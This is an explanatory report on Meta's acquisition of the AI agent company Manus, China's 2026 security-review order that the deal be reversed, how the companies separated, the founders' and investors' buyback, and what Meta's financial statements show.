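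Meta promised to end Chinese ownership, so the Chinese investors had to sell all their shares, though the founders and staff could stay on under Meta. Smith expected the promise to help Meta avoid objections from American politicians, since Cornyn and others had complained about American money supporting a Chinese company. But it also gave Beijing more reason to object, because an American company would own the technology outright.

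### What Meta wanted

Manus's existing revenue was too small to be Meta's reason for buying it. Smith reports that Manus announced a revenue run rate of $125 million in December 2025. Meta paid $2 billion, about 16 times that run rate. Meta's own revenue that quarter was $59.9 billion, or about $125 million every five hours.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the purchase to investors on 28 January 2026 (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He said that many businesses already paid for Manus to improve their results, and that Meta wanted to build that kind of tool into the software businesses use to manage their advertising and pages. Manus would then reach the "many, many millions of businesses" that rely on Meta's platforms.

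This makes sense for a company that gets 97% of its revenue from advertising. A small shop that buys ads on Instagram may have no one to study which ones worked, write new ones and update the website to match. If an agent did all of that well, the shop would have reason to spend more on ads, and Meta could profit even if it charged little for the agent.

Meta also planned to use the technology in consumer products, including its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's Llama models had a reputation for trailing OpenAI's and Google's at the time, as SiliconANGLE notes, and investors wanted the company's enormous spending on AI to produce a business. Manus had a working agent with paying customers, and the agent didn't depend on the quality of Meta's models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suggested to SiliconANGLE that Meta might also show ads to people while they supervised the agent's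 work. Meta had not announced such a plan.

On 18 March 2026, Manus announced connections to Meta's Ads Manager, Instagram and Instagram's marketplace for hiring creators. These let the agent work with a customer's accounts on those services, which was a start on the integration Zuckerberg had described.

On Meta's earnings call on 29 April, two days after China's order, an analyst asked about Manus's strategic importance. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, replied only that the company was "still working through the details" (*First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Earlier in the call, she had announced a public test that let advertisers connect their Meta ad accounts directly to an AI agent, so they could run campaigns with tools they already used. Meta could therefore offer advertisers part of what it had wanted from Manus without owning the company.

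## Why, and on what legal ground, did China order the sale undone?

China ordered the sale undone under its security review of foreign investment, which allows the government to examine and prohibit investments that may affect national security. The government has never explained how the review applied to a company that had moved to Singapore, or what harm it expected from the sale. Chinese lawyers and state-affiliated commentators argue that a Chinese team built Manus in China, and that the company's move abroad and its sale to Meta amounted to a single transfer of a Chinese business to an American buyer.

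### From the January inquiry to the April order

The Ministry of Commerce announced an inquiry on 8 January 2026, ten days after the sale. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, told a press briefing that companies must follow Chinese law when they invest overseas, export technology, transfer data across borders or take part in cross-border mergers and acquisitions. He said the ministry would examine whether the Manus purchase complied with rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026).

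Later accounts often merge his two lists into one. In an analysis on the site of Chambers, a legal publisher, a Chinese disputes lawyer adds data transfer and cross-border acquisitions to the three areas of law above that the ministry planned to assess. In Xinhua's report, those two appear only in the general reminder to companies. Neither version includes security review, the procedure that China eventually used. But unnamed people told Bloomberg the same day that regulators were also considering possible national security implications (Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta's $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026)).

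The Financial Times reported on 25 March that the NDRC had summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing that month. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Both men were based in Singapore. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, citing the same report, adds that they could still travel within China.

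It is unclear how formal the restriction was. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described it as guidance to stay for the time being, not an official exit ban. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 26 March that he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus Executives* (2026)), and the Commerce Ministry gave a similar answer a week later. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, nonetheless reports the ban on Xiao as fact. The distinction may not have mattered much to the founders, since the agency that reportedly told them to stay was also deciding what would happen to their company.

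The one-sentence order followed on 27 April. According to the English version in Cheng's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* (China Daily, 2026), the security review office barred "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and told the parties to reverse it. The NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as Associated Press notes in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). State media did name Meta. The American law firm O'Melveny writes in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that this was the first time China had used these rules to order the reversal of a completed deal.

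Meta responded that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". It did not say which country's law it meant, so the statement could mean either that China's rules didn't cover the sale or that they did and Meta had followed them. Meta did not challenge the order, so it never had to clarify its position in public.

### The security review law

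The legal basis is the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, a 23-article regulation that took effect on 18 January 2021. English translations are available in the *Investment Laws Navigator*, a database run by the United Nations' trade and development body, and from the law firm Baker McKenzie (National Development and Reform Commission's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020)). The review office sits inside the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), but the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry lead it jointly, which may explain why the ministry announced the inquiry and the NDRC published the result.

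Article 2 requires a review of any foreign investment that affects or may affect national security. It defines foreign investment as activity that foreign investors carry out "directly or indirectly" in China, such as starting a company there or buying the shares or assets of a Chinese company. The definition also covers investing in China by other means.

In a simple case of indirect investment, an American firm buys a Cayman Islands company whose only asset is a software business in Shanghai. The Cayman company is still the Shanghai business's shareholder, but the American firm now controls both.

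Under Article 4, investors must file certain deals with the office before carrying them out. They must file any investment in the defence industry, however small the stake. In other important sectors, they must file only if they gain "actual control" of the business. Lawyers place Manus in two of these sectors, "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies".

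An investor has actual control if it holds at least half of the shares. It also has control if a smaller stake carries enough votes to strongly influence the board or shareholders, or if some other arrangement gives it major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta bought all of Manus, so it clearly gained control of whatever it bought. The Measures contain no list of products, so the office decides whether an AI agent counts as *important* information technology.

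A filing can go through three stages, and the investor has to wait for the result of each one.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | 15 working days from a complete filing | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, with extensions in special circumstances | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

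The full process takes up to 105 working days, or about five months, without an extension. Time the parties spend supplying extra documents doesn't count toward that limit. They can change or cancel the deal during the review.

Under Article 9, after a special review, the office clears an investment that will not affect national security and prohibits one that will. It can instead allow the deal with conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep certain data in China, if these would remove the effect on national security and the parties accept them in writing. The office must therefore have concluded that Meta's purchase would affect national security, although it published no such finding.

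If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, Article 12 requires it to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline. The parties must also take any other steps needed to restore the situation that existed before the investment. The Measures set no time limit for reviewing a completed purchase, so having already paid for Manus and taken ownership did not protect Meta.

Meta and Manus did not file before the sale, according to Shen Ziying, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) who specialises in these reviews. Under Article 16, the office first orders parties in that situation to file, and if they refuse, it orders them to undo the investment. But the NDRC announced a prohibition, which under Article 9 is the result of a special review. The parties may therefore have filed after the office told them to, although neither has confirmed it. The timing would fit,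 since the order came fewer than 80 weekdays after the ministry's January announcement.

The decision cannot be appealed. Under Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), a security review decision made in accordance with the law "shall be final". According to Chambers, this rules out both a lawsuit and administrative reconsideration, in which a government body looks at a decision again. Security review is an exception to Article 26 of the same law, which generally allows foreign-funded companies to use both against official acts.

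Companies therefore have to make their case before the decision. *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a system in which companies often approach officials while still designing a deal, and change or drop it if the response is bad. Public prohibitions are rare as a result. Chambers infers that the Manus order probably followed failed talks. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, said on state television that regulators had consulted the relevant parties, but nobody has published an account of what they discussed.

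### How buying a Singapore company can count as investing in China

When the sale closed, Manus had its headquarters and core team in Singapore, and its buyer was American. The NDRC has not explained how such a deal could be foreign investment in China. The fullest reconstructions come from Chambers and from CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), an article by Shen and two other JT&N partners. Together they give roughly this argument:

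1. Manus began as a Chinese business. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version, and Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025.
2. The business left China in stages. When the group decided in June 2025 to move its headquarters, the core business was still in Beijing. The group then transferred key staff and technology abroad and left its Chinese companies with minor operations.
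3. Regulators look at the substance of a deal and not its legal form, so they treat the transfer abroad and the later sale as parts of one arrangement.
4. Through that arrangement, a foreign investor acquired a Chinese business by way of Singapore. This makes it an "indirect" investment under Article 2.
5. The business works in important information technology, and Meta gained actual control of it. Article 4 therefore required a filing before the sale, and Article 12 allowed the office to have the sale undone.

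Security review covers the case only if officials can treat the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one arrangement, in which a foreign buyer acquired a business that had been in China. The move alone was not a foreign investment in China, because the group was shifting assets between companies that its founders controlled. Meta was a foreign investor, but most of what it bought was no longer in China.

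JT&N's partners say officials can do this even when the earlier transfer was between related companies. Chambers makes the same point, calling Meta's purchase the "trigger" for the review and the earlier activity in China its basis.

There may be a simpler argument for the same result. JT&N's partners write that the founder and investors held their Beijing company through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. If the Cayman company still owned the Beijing one when Meta bought it, the sale was an ordinary indirect acquisition of a Chinese company, like the Shanghai example. The office would then have to explain only why a company left with minor operations was important to national security.

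Nobody has disclosed which companies Meta bought, and accounts of what remained in China conflict. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, states that the original Chinese company was dissolved. JT&N's partners say the Chinese companies kept some non-core work. They also name a different company, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, as the one that launched Manus. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology announced the October 2026 funding round, so at least that company seems to have survived.

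Several lawyers think the NDRC's use of the word "project" supports the look-through argument. O'Melveny points out that the NDRC referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of a particular company, apparently to stress that it was looking past the corporate structure to the underlying Chinese business. Chambers similarly reads the word as covering the product, technology and team as they moved from one company to another.

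The word "project" may simply mean the deal itself. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the same phrase as "the Manus acquisition project". Chinese law also uses the word in this sense elsewhere, for example in Article 29 of the Foreign Investment Law, which covers the approval and registration of a "foreign investment project". The look-through argument doesn't depend on the word, and the word alone is weak evidence that the NDRC adopted the argument.

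### The objection that Manus had already left

The main objection to the order is that the Measures apply to investment within China, and Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, raised this soon after the order (*China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*). Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* likewise describes the order as a claim of authority over a deal between two non-Chinese companies.

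The wording of Article 2 favours the objection. "Directly or indirectly" describes how someone invests, but the investment must be in China either way, and the catch-all for "other means" has the same limit. On an ordinary reading, the buyer must acquire something that is in China at the time, though it may do so through a chain of foreign companies.

The reply is mainly practical. If moving abroad were enough to avoid review, any Chinese company could transfer its staff and code to Singapore and sell itself a few months later. Manus closed its sale about six months after it decided to move. That risk gives China a good reason to want power over such deals, but it doesn't show that the Measures already grant it. Chambers, which broadly defends China's approach, accepts that the NDRC never identified the exact legal link between Manus's past in China and the rules on foreign investment.

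The limits of this power are also unclear. Morgan Lewis infers that the NDRC considered where Manus developed its technology, where its engineers gained their expertise and how its intellectual property left the Chinese company. A company can't change these past facts by staying abroad longer. Chambers puts more weight on whether research, staff and control are still connected to China. A company could eventually fall outside that test, but Chambers concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection is enough.

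Suppose a founder left Shanghai for Singapore in 2018 with an early version of a program, and has since replaced nearly all of the code and hired a local team. An American firm that bought the company in 2027 would probably be safe from an order to undo the sale if the decision depends on the company's present connections to China, but it might not be if the decision depends on where the technology originated.

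Trivium China wrote that Beijing might base its case on Manus's remaining operations in China, or might argue that the technology should never have left. The choice would affect how far the precedent extends. Other companies could avoid the first argument by closing their Chinese subsidiaries completely before a sale, but they could do much less about having first developed their technology in China.

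None of this helped Meta, because no court was going to rule on it. Trivium doubted that China could enforce the order against two companies outside its territory, but China had other ways to put pressure on them. Two of Manus's founders were reportedly unable to leave the country. Meta's Chinese advertising business brought in $18 billion in 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, even though China blocks Meta's platforms. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada thinks this income probably explains why Meta gave way. Meta's compliance is therefore better evidence of China's bargaining power than of the strength of its legal argument.

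### Laws that China mentioned but did not apply

The security review rules are the only ones China is known to have applied to the sale. Officials mentioned several others in January, and press reports mentioned still others.

| Area of law | Public status | What it would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | Applied in the order of 27 April | Meta's purchase as a whole |
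| Export control and technology export | The Commerce Ministry said it would examine compliance | The transfer of controlled technology abroad |
| Overseas investment | The Commerce Ministry said it would examine compliance | Money or assets that the Chinese companies put into foreign ones |
| Cross-border data transfer | The Commerce Ministry mentioned it in general terms | Important or personal data leaving China |
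| Cross-border mergers and acquisitions | The Commerce Ministry mentioned it in general terms | Approval for certain restructurings and sales |
| Competition | Press reports only | Harm to competition |
| Tax and currency flows | Press reports only | Unpaid tax or improper movement of funds |

Many lawyers and policy specialists had expected China to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs. But China's catalogue of restricted technologies has no entry for AI agents, language models or generative AI. The nearest entry is for information processing. Morgan Lewis notes that it covers personalised recommendations, which China added in 2020 to control recommendation algorithms. According to Chambers, it also covers some speech technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Manus's harness doesn't clearly match either description.

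Export controls also don't allow regulators to reverse a change of ownership, and neither do the data transfer rules, according to O'Melveny. China's competition authority can review deals that companies didn't have to report, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. Security review allowed the NDRC to undo the whole purchase without publishing its reasons.

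In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, gives more weight to the other laws. He thinks the deal raised serious concerns about technology exports and probably about data as well. But he says the export concern depends on whether Manus's technology falls into a controlled category, which no authority has publicly decided.

The case for a data violation is also uncertain. Benchmark's lawyers said in 2025 that Manus kept its data outside China, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that investigators focused on how the company restructured and relocated.

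The rules on overseas investment are the most relevant to the step that particularly troubled Chinese commentators. If the Beijing company gave money, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore one, it may have needed approval from the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry. No authority has said whether that happened. China has since adopted broader regulations on outward investment, but they took effect on 1 July 2026, and the NDRC did not cite them in April.

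### Official reasons and other people's explanations

The only official reason given for the order is that the office acted in accordance with Chinese laws and regulations. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes that the NDRC treated the transfer of Manus's core team, research, training data and intellectual property to Singapore as a security concern and an attempt to avoid oversight. Officials may well have thought this, but the NDRC has not said so publicly.

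The explanation is much closer to what state-affiliated media said in the days after the order. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises several of these commentaries. The most detailed came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account interviewed Shen and Xu Shan, a department director at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research organisation.

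Xu said Manus had used an offshore structure to move its headquarters and control abroad, had concentrated algorithm development and model training in Singapore, and was having its entire technical team absorbed into a large foreign company. He said a review was necessary because the core technology and team would in effect leave China if Meta gained control. Shen was also concerned about where the training data came from and whether stored user data included sensitive information from China.

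According to the same commentary, China chose a security review because it considers the transaction as a whole, while export controls and data rules each deal with one element. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, told CCTV that if China let the Manus sale stand, more companies might use the same method and put their commercial interests ahead of national development and security.

These commentaries are the best available guide to official thinking, because state-affiliated outlets would be unlikely to publish an explanation that the government rejected. They are not, however, findings by the review office. Shen also both spoke to Yuyuantantian and co-wrote the JT&N article, so agreement between the commentaries and the legal analyses is not independent confirmation.

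Xu's reference to model training doesn't fit Manus very well, because the agent ran on models that other companies had trained, apart from some reported fine-tuning. In 2025, Benchmark's lawyers cited this use of outside models to argue that the American investment rules didn't apply. Chinese commentators were calling Manus a key technology in 2026.

Both descriptions are defensible. Unlike the American rules, the Chinese Measures set no threshold for training, so the office could protect a harness, or the team that knew how to build one, even if its models came from California.

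Lawyers outside the government have suggested broader motives. Morgan Lewis thinks China wanted to stop companies from using publicly funded research and locally trained talent to build a product and then taking it abroad. It also thinks a successful sale would have shown other companies how to avoid security review. Zhou Mi makes a similar argument. Zhou emphasises the contest with the United States and says the sale would have handed a leading Chinese AI company to a large American one. Chambers adds a concern that American technology companies buy promising foreign rivals to remove them, but offers no evidence that Meta meant to do that with Manus.

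Others explain the order by its timing, less than three weeks before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada calls it a deliberate test of how Washington would react. This is possible, but the evidence is little more than the date and the quiet American response. The inquiry had been open since January, and a review that began then would have been due to finish around that time anyway. Geopolitechs explains the quiet response more simply, saying that some American officials and politicians had never liked Manus's links with American companies either.

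### An American order against a completed purchase

The United States has also ordered a company to give up a business it had already bought. In 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, acquired Musical.ly, a video app with a large American audience, and later merged the two apps. On 14 August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets and hand over its rights to American users' data within 90 days (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok*, 2020).

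The case resembles Manus's. ByteDance had not notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, and CFIUS opened its review two years after the sale. ByteDance and Musical.ly were both Cayman Islands companies. CFIUS still had jurisdiction over the sale because it treats a company with a substantial presence in the United States as a US entity wherever it is registered, as Crowell & Moring's *CFIUS Review Culminates in Order Directing ByteDance, Ltd. to Divest TikTok* explains.

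The United States, however, had a stronger claim to jurisdiction, because Musical.ly had a business, users and data there when ByteDance bought it. Manus had moved its core business out of China before Meta's purchase, so China had to rely much more on the company's past there.

The American government also explained its decision more fully. CFIUS does most of its work in secret, but the White House's *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* names both companies and records a finding of "credible evidence" that ByteDance might act in ways that threatened national security. The NDRC published neither the parties' names nor a finding.

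China got its result much faster. Meta completed its operational split from Manus less than seven weeks after the order. ByteDance did not sell within the 90 days, and it kept control of TikTok's American business until January 2026, when a joint venture with majority American ownership took over under a separate 2024 law.

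## How was a completed acquisition taken apart, and who paid?

Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems in June 2026, and Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, after deleting some of its users' data. According to press reports, Manus's earlier Chinese investors bought the company back for $2 billion, about what Meta had paid. Meta therefore seems to have recovered most of its money from those buyers, without a refund from the shareholders who had sold to it in December.

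### The split inside Meta

Since the start of June, Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to people familiar with the matter. Fan and Griffin's *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* also describes an internal memo in which Meta said it was "sunsetting" Manus, meaning withdrawing it gradually. Meta told staff in the memo to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems and not to start new ones.

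Meta was ending its own use of Manus, but the service continued. Manus kept adding features, including data from Similarweb and functions from Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Customers could still connect the agent to Meta's Ads Manager and Instagram. These connections were compatible with the split because they don't require Meta and Manus to share an owner or internal systems. A customer who connects an Instagram account lets the agent use only that account, much as with Gmail.

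Meta locked Manus out of its network while it still owned the company and had no buyer. The founders were still looking for money in June. Competition regulators often demand a similar separation, called a hold-separate arrangement, while an owner looks for a buyer, so that the business can operate on its own when it is sold.

Separating the staff may have been harder, since Manus's employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. Neither company has said when the employees moved out.

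Even less is public about the technology. China's security review rules required the parties to restore the situation before the investment, which would presumably cover any code or data that Manus had given Meta. Neither company has published a list of what Meta received or an account of how Meta removed it.

The instruction to move projects shows why a clean removal is difficult. Suppose a Meta team had used Manus to produce a weekly report on advertising sales. After the move, the team would lose the agent but keep the old reports, the instructions its members had written and a good idea of which parts of the job an agent could do. It's hard to say which of those belonged to Manus.

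### Deleting and restoring users' data

Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, announced that the company would soon be independent again and would delete the data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. Those users could back up their data first and restore it afterwards. Other users could continue as usual.

| Singapore time | What affected users could do |
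|---|---|
| 11 August to 7:59 a.m. on 23 August | Use Manus and make backups, with no charge for the period |
| 8:00 a.m. on 23 August to 7:59 a.m. on 25 August | Nothing, because Manus closed their accounts while it deleted the data |
| From 8:00 a.m. on 25 August | Restore their backups and use Manus again |

Suppose a designer in Berlin signed up for Manus in October 2025 and found out in August that the deletion would affect her account. She ran the backup tool on 15 August. Five days later she had Manus write another report, so she had to run the tool again to include it. The backup period ended at 1:59 a.m. her time on 23 August. For the next two days she couldn't open her account, even to look at projects from 2025 that Manus was not going to delete. From 2:00 a.m. on 25 August she could restore her backup. Without one, she would have lost nearly eight months of work.

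Manus sent notices in its app and by email, with several reminders. People who had registered with an Apple ID or a Facebook account got only the in-app notices, because Manus didn't have their email addresses. Anyone in that group who didn't open the app for two weeks in August could easily have missed the deadline. Manus promised a bonus to users who came back and restored their data, and said on 1 September that there was no deadline for restoring it. Manus didn't make clear in its August notice whether the backups went to users' own devices or to separate storage.

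Manus has not said how many users the deletion affected, how it identified them or which countries' rules required it. The notice refers only to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) points out that the company didn't specify them. Manus did say that the deletion was unrelated to a data breach and that it stores user data in the United States and Singapore.

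Privacy or data transfer laws that depend on where a user lives would explain the deletion better than China's order does. The order was meant to reverse the acquisition's effects, and the cut-off date is the date of the acquisition, but the order applied to the whole sale and gives no obvious reason to delete only some users' data. Under a privacy or data transfer law, Manus's new owners might not be free to take over data from the months when Meta owned the service, but users could choose to hand it over by restoring a backup. That would explain why Manus deleted data that users could put back a day later.

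This is a guess, and the notice contains only a weak clue about the places involved. The deadlines are given in US Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time. Affected users may have lived in those regions, or Manus may have used the time zones where it has many customers.

Manus announced on 1 September that it had "formally resumed independent operations" and that its founders would continue to lead it. Neither Manus nor Meta has given the date the shares changed hands.

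### What Meta could not give back

Meta could sell the shares and delete files, but its employees still know whatever they learned about Manus. Frank Aquila, a mergers and acquisitions lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, raised this problem with The Information in the week of China's order. He said that undoing the completed deal would be "close to unprecedented", and that it was almost impossible to put the "genie back in the bottle". He also thought it would set a "dangerous" standard for companies hoping to do cross-border deals.

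This kind of knowledge matters a lot for Manus because much of its harness consists of small design decisions. For instance, a Meta engineer who learned why Manus keeps failed steps in an agent's record could apply that lesson in new code, even after Manus's code was deleted. A confidentiality agreement could forbid this, but Manus would have trouble proving a breach. Neither company has said whether they signed such an agreement.

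The loss is easy to overstate, though, because Ji Yichao had already published that lesson and several others, and Meta's engineers could have read them without buying the company. Meta and Manus also worked together for only about five months before the June cut-off. Meta has since launched its own agent, Muse, but no public evidence shows whether its design draws on Manus.

Manus's staff also kept what they had learned at Meta. They had worked in its offices and connected their agent to its advertising tools, which probably taught them a lot about how businesses buy ads on Instagram and Facebook. Manus can still use that knowledge to sell its agent to the same businesses.

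### What the sellers had already received

In principle, the parties could have reversed the sale by having the old shareholders return Meta's money and take back their shares, but this was no longer simple by the time of the order. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had received their proceeds, as Fan and Griffin report, and Benchmark had already distributed its own to its fund's investors.

A venture capital firm mostly invests money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. When it sells a stake at a profit, it usually pays most of the proceeds to those institutions and keeps a share of the profit. So by late April, much of what Meta had paid Benchmark had probably gone to institutions that had never dealt with Meta or Manus.

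Benchmark has not published its proceeds, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate. Yahoo Finance's *Meta just bought Manus, an AI startup everyone has been talking about* gives the post-money valuation in the April 2025 round as $500 million, so the $75 million of new money bought 15% of the company. Benchmark led the round, but other investors may have supplied part of the $75 million. The second row of the table assumes they supplied a third of it.

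| Benchmark's investment | Stake | Proceeds at a price of $2 billion | Proceeds at a price of $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 15% | $300 million | $375 million |
| $50 million | 10% | $200 million | $250 million |

The higher price comes from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, which puts the deal at about $2.5 billion, including retention payments to key employees. Those payments would go to staff, not shareholders, so the last column is probably too high. At $2 billion, Benchmark made four times its money, regardless of how much of the round it contributed.

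The estimate assumes that Benchmark neither bought nor sold other Manus shares, that the sellers split the price in proportion to their holdings, that Meta paid in full, and that Manus issued no new shares between the round and the sale. If Manus had issued 10% more shares to reward employees, a 15% stake would have shrunk to 13.6% and brought in about $273 million at the lower price.

Benchmark may have owned more than this. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) describes it as Manus's largest shareholder before the Meta deal. Yet Xiao Hong, the chief executive, held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. The simplest explanation is that Caixin means the largest *outside* investor, which Benchmark could well be with 15%. Xiao may also have held a smaller share of the parent company than of the Beijing one. But if Benchmark did own more than any founder,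 it may have bought shares outside the April round, and the table understates its proceeds.

Aquila thought Meta would have difficulty recovering the money from Manus's investors. China's review office had little practical power over Benchmark, an American venture firm. Meta would have needed a refund clause in the sale contract or a convincing claim that the sellers had misled it. Even then, Benchmark might have had to ask its own investors for the money. Fund agreements sometimes allow that, but usually only up to a certain amount and for a limited time.

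### The $2 billion buyback

Meta would not need refunds if it could sell Manus at a good price. In May, according to Bloomberg, the three founders were discussing how to raise about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, at a valuation of at least the $2 billion that Meta had paid. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Khanna, 2026, *China's Manus founders seek $1 billion to undo Meta takeover*).

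One billion dollars would have covered only half of that price. Khanna does not explain the difference, but the founders may have planned to make up the rest with their own proceeds from the sale, with loans, or by persuading former shareholders to exchange their cash for shares again.

By 18 June, the reported plan depended much more on the former shareholders. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relays a story from The Information, in which two people with direct knowledge said that the company's early Chinese backers, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy it for $2 billion. HSG and ZhenFund were considering using new capital, which suggests that they would not simply hand back the money they had received in December. Reuters could not verify this story either.

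The Next Web's *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* describes a similar group, made up mostly of returning original backers, with room for new investors. The publication expected Benchmark to stay out.

Caixin reported on 12 August that former investors had bought Manus back for $2 billion. A person close to Manus told the magazine that the buyers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, but not Benchmark. The same person said Tencent had acquired Benchmark's former stake and become the largest shareholder. Since Benchmark had sold its shares to Meta in December, Tencent would have bought that stake from Meta. If the stake was 15% of the company, it would have cost about $300 million at the buyback price, on top of whatever Tencent paid to regain its own earlier holding.

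Reports from June and August put the price at $2 billion. That figure is fairly reliable, though Meta and the buyers have not confirmed it and several of the reports may come from the same few people.

If the price was the same both times, the buyback roughly restored the position of the investors who returned. A fund that received $100 million for its shares in December and paid $100 million for the same shares in August would have lost little except taxes and fees, and would have had the use of the money for several months. A fund that had already distributed its $100 million to its investors would have needed to find the money elsewhere, perhaps from a newer fund with different investors. In that case, the shares would now belong to different people from those who profited in December.

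Benchmark kept its gain but gave up any later rise in Manus's value. At the $4 billion valuation reported for the October round, a 15% stake from the buyback would have been worth between $525 million and $600 million, depending on whether the $4 billion included the new investment. Benchmark's reasons for staying out are not public. One plausible reason is that the US Treasury had already questioned its first investment in Manus, and a second would have gone into a company that Beijing had just forced an American owner to sell.

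The reversal worked without refunds because the buyers still thought Manus was worth what Meta had paid. If they had valued it at only $1 billion by August, Meta would have had to accept a loss of about $1 billion or try to recover it from the sellers, so Aquila's doubts about recovery were never tested. A start-up could easily lose half its value during eight months of uncertainty over its ownership, and the next buyer in Meta's position may not find anyone willing to pay the original price.

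### What Meta's accounts show

Meta's accounts for the first half of 2026 don't state a price, gain or loss for Manus. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to American regulators for January to March, came out on 30 April, three days after China's order, but neither the financial statements nor their notes mention Manus. The notes do cover new infrastructure contracts from April worth about $24 billion, so Meta probably considered the Manus order too small to need its own disclosure.

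The cash figures don't show the purchase price either. Meta spent $372 million on businesses and intangible assets during the quarter, far less than Manus's price. The simplest explanation is that it had already paid most of the sellers in December.

At the end of March, however, Meta still owed $2.17 billion for acquisitions. This is close to the reported price of Manus, but the total covers every business and intangible asset Meta hadn't fully paid for, and the report doesn't name them. If the debt was for Manus, Meta must have paid it in April, because Benchmark had distributed its proceeds by the end of that month.

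Meta (2026) published its second-quarter results on 29 July, again without mentioning Manus. The results show that goodwill fell by $1.34 billion, from $24.75 billion at the end of March to $23.41 billion at the end of June, which might reflect the separation.

Goodwill is the part of an acquisition's price that the buyer can't assign to specific assets such as cash, software or customer contracts. If a company pays $2 billion for a start-up with $500 million of such assets, it records the other $1.5 billion as goodwill. When the company commits to selling the business, accounting rules generally require it to move the goodwill and the other assets into a separate category for things it is about to sell. Meta's goodwill fell by $1.34 billion in the quarter of China's order, which would be about the right size for Manus. But Meta gave no reason for the drop, and a different sale or a write-down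 could also have caused it.

The same results include $2.4 billion of charges for legal proceedings, which are almost certainly unrelated to Manus, although the amount is also close to its price. Meta was facing large lawsuits over other matters, including the effects of its apps on young people, and China's order was not a court case.

Since the buyback appears to have happened in August, any gain or loss from it would belong in Meta's accounts for July to September. The gain or loss would be the difference between the price the buyers paid and Manus's value on Meta's books. For example, if Meta valued Manus at $2.1 billion and received $2 billion, it would record a loss of $100 million. That is about 0.6% of Meta's second-quarter net income, small enough for Meta to include in a larger total without listing it separately.

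A loss of that kind would not include all of Meta's costs. Meta also paid for lawyers and for combining the two companies and separating them again, and it may have paid some of the employee retention money. But it collected Manus's subscription income while it owned the company. Even if Meta had recovered nothing from the buyback, the $2 billion would have equaled only about six days of its capital spending in the second quarter.

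## Who invested in the October 2026 round, and what terms are known?

Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, both new investors in Manus, led the October round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which had just bought the company back from Meta, also took part. Manus has disclosed almost nothing about the terms, and the reported $4 billion valuation was a target that it has not confirmed.

### What the company announced

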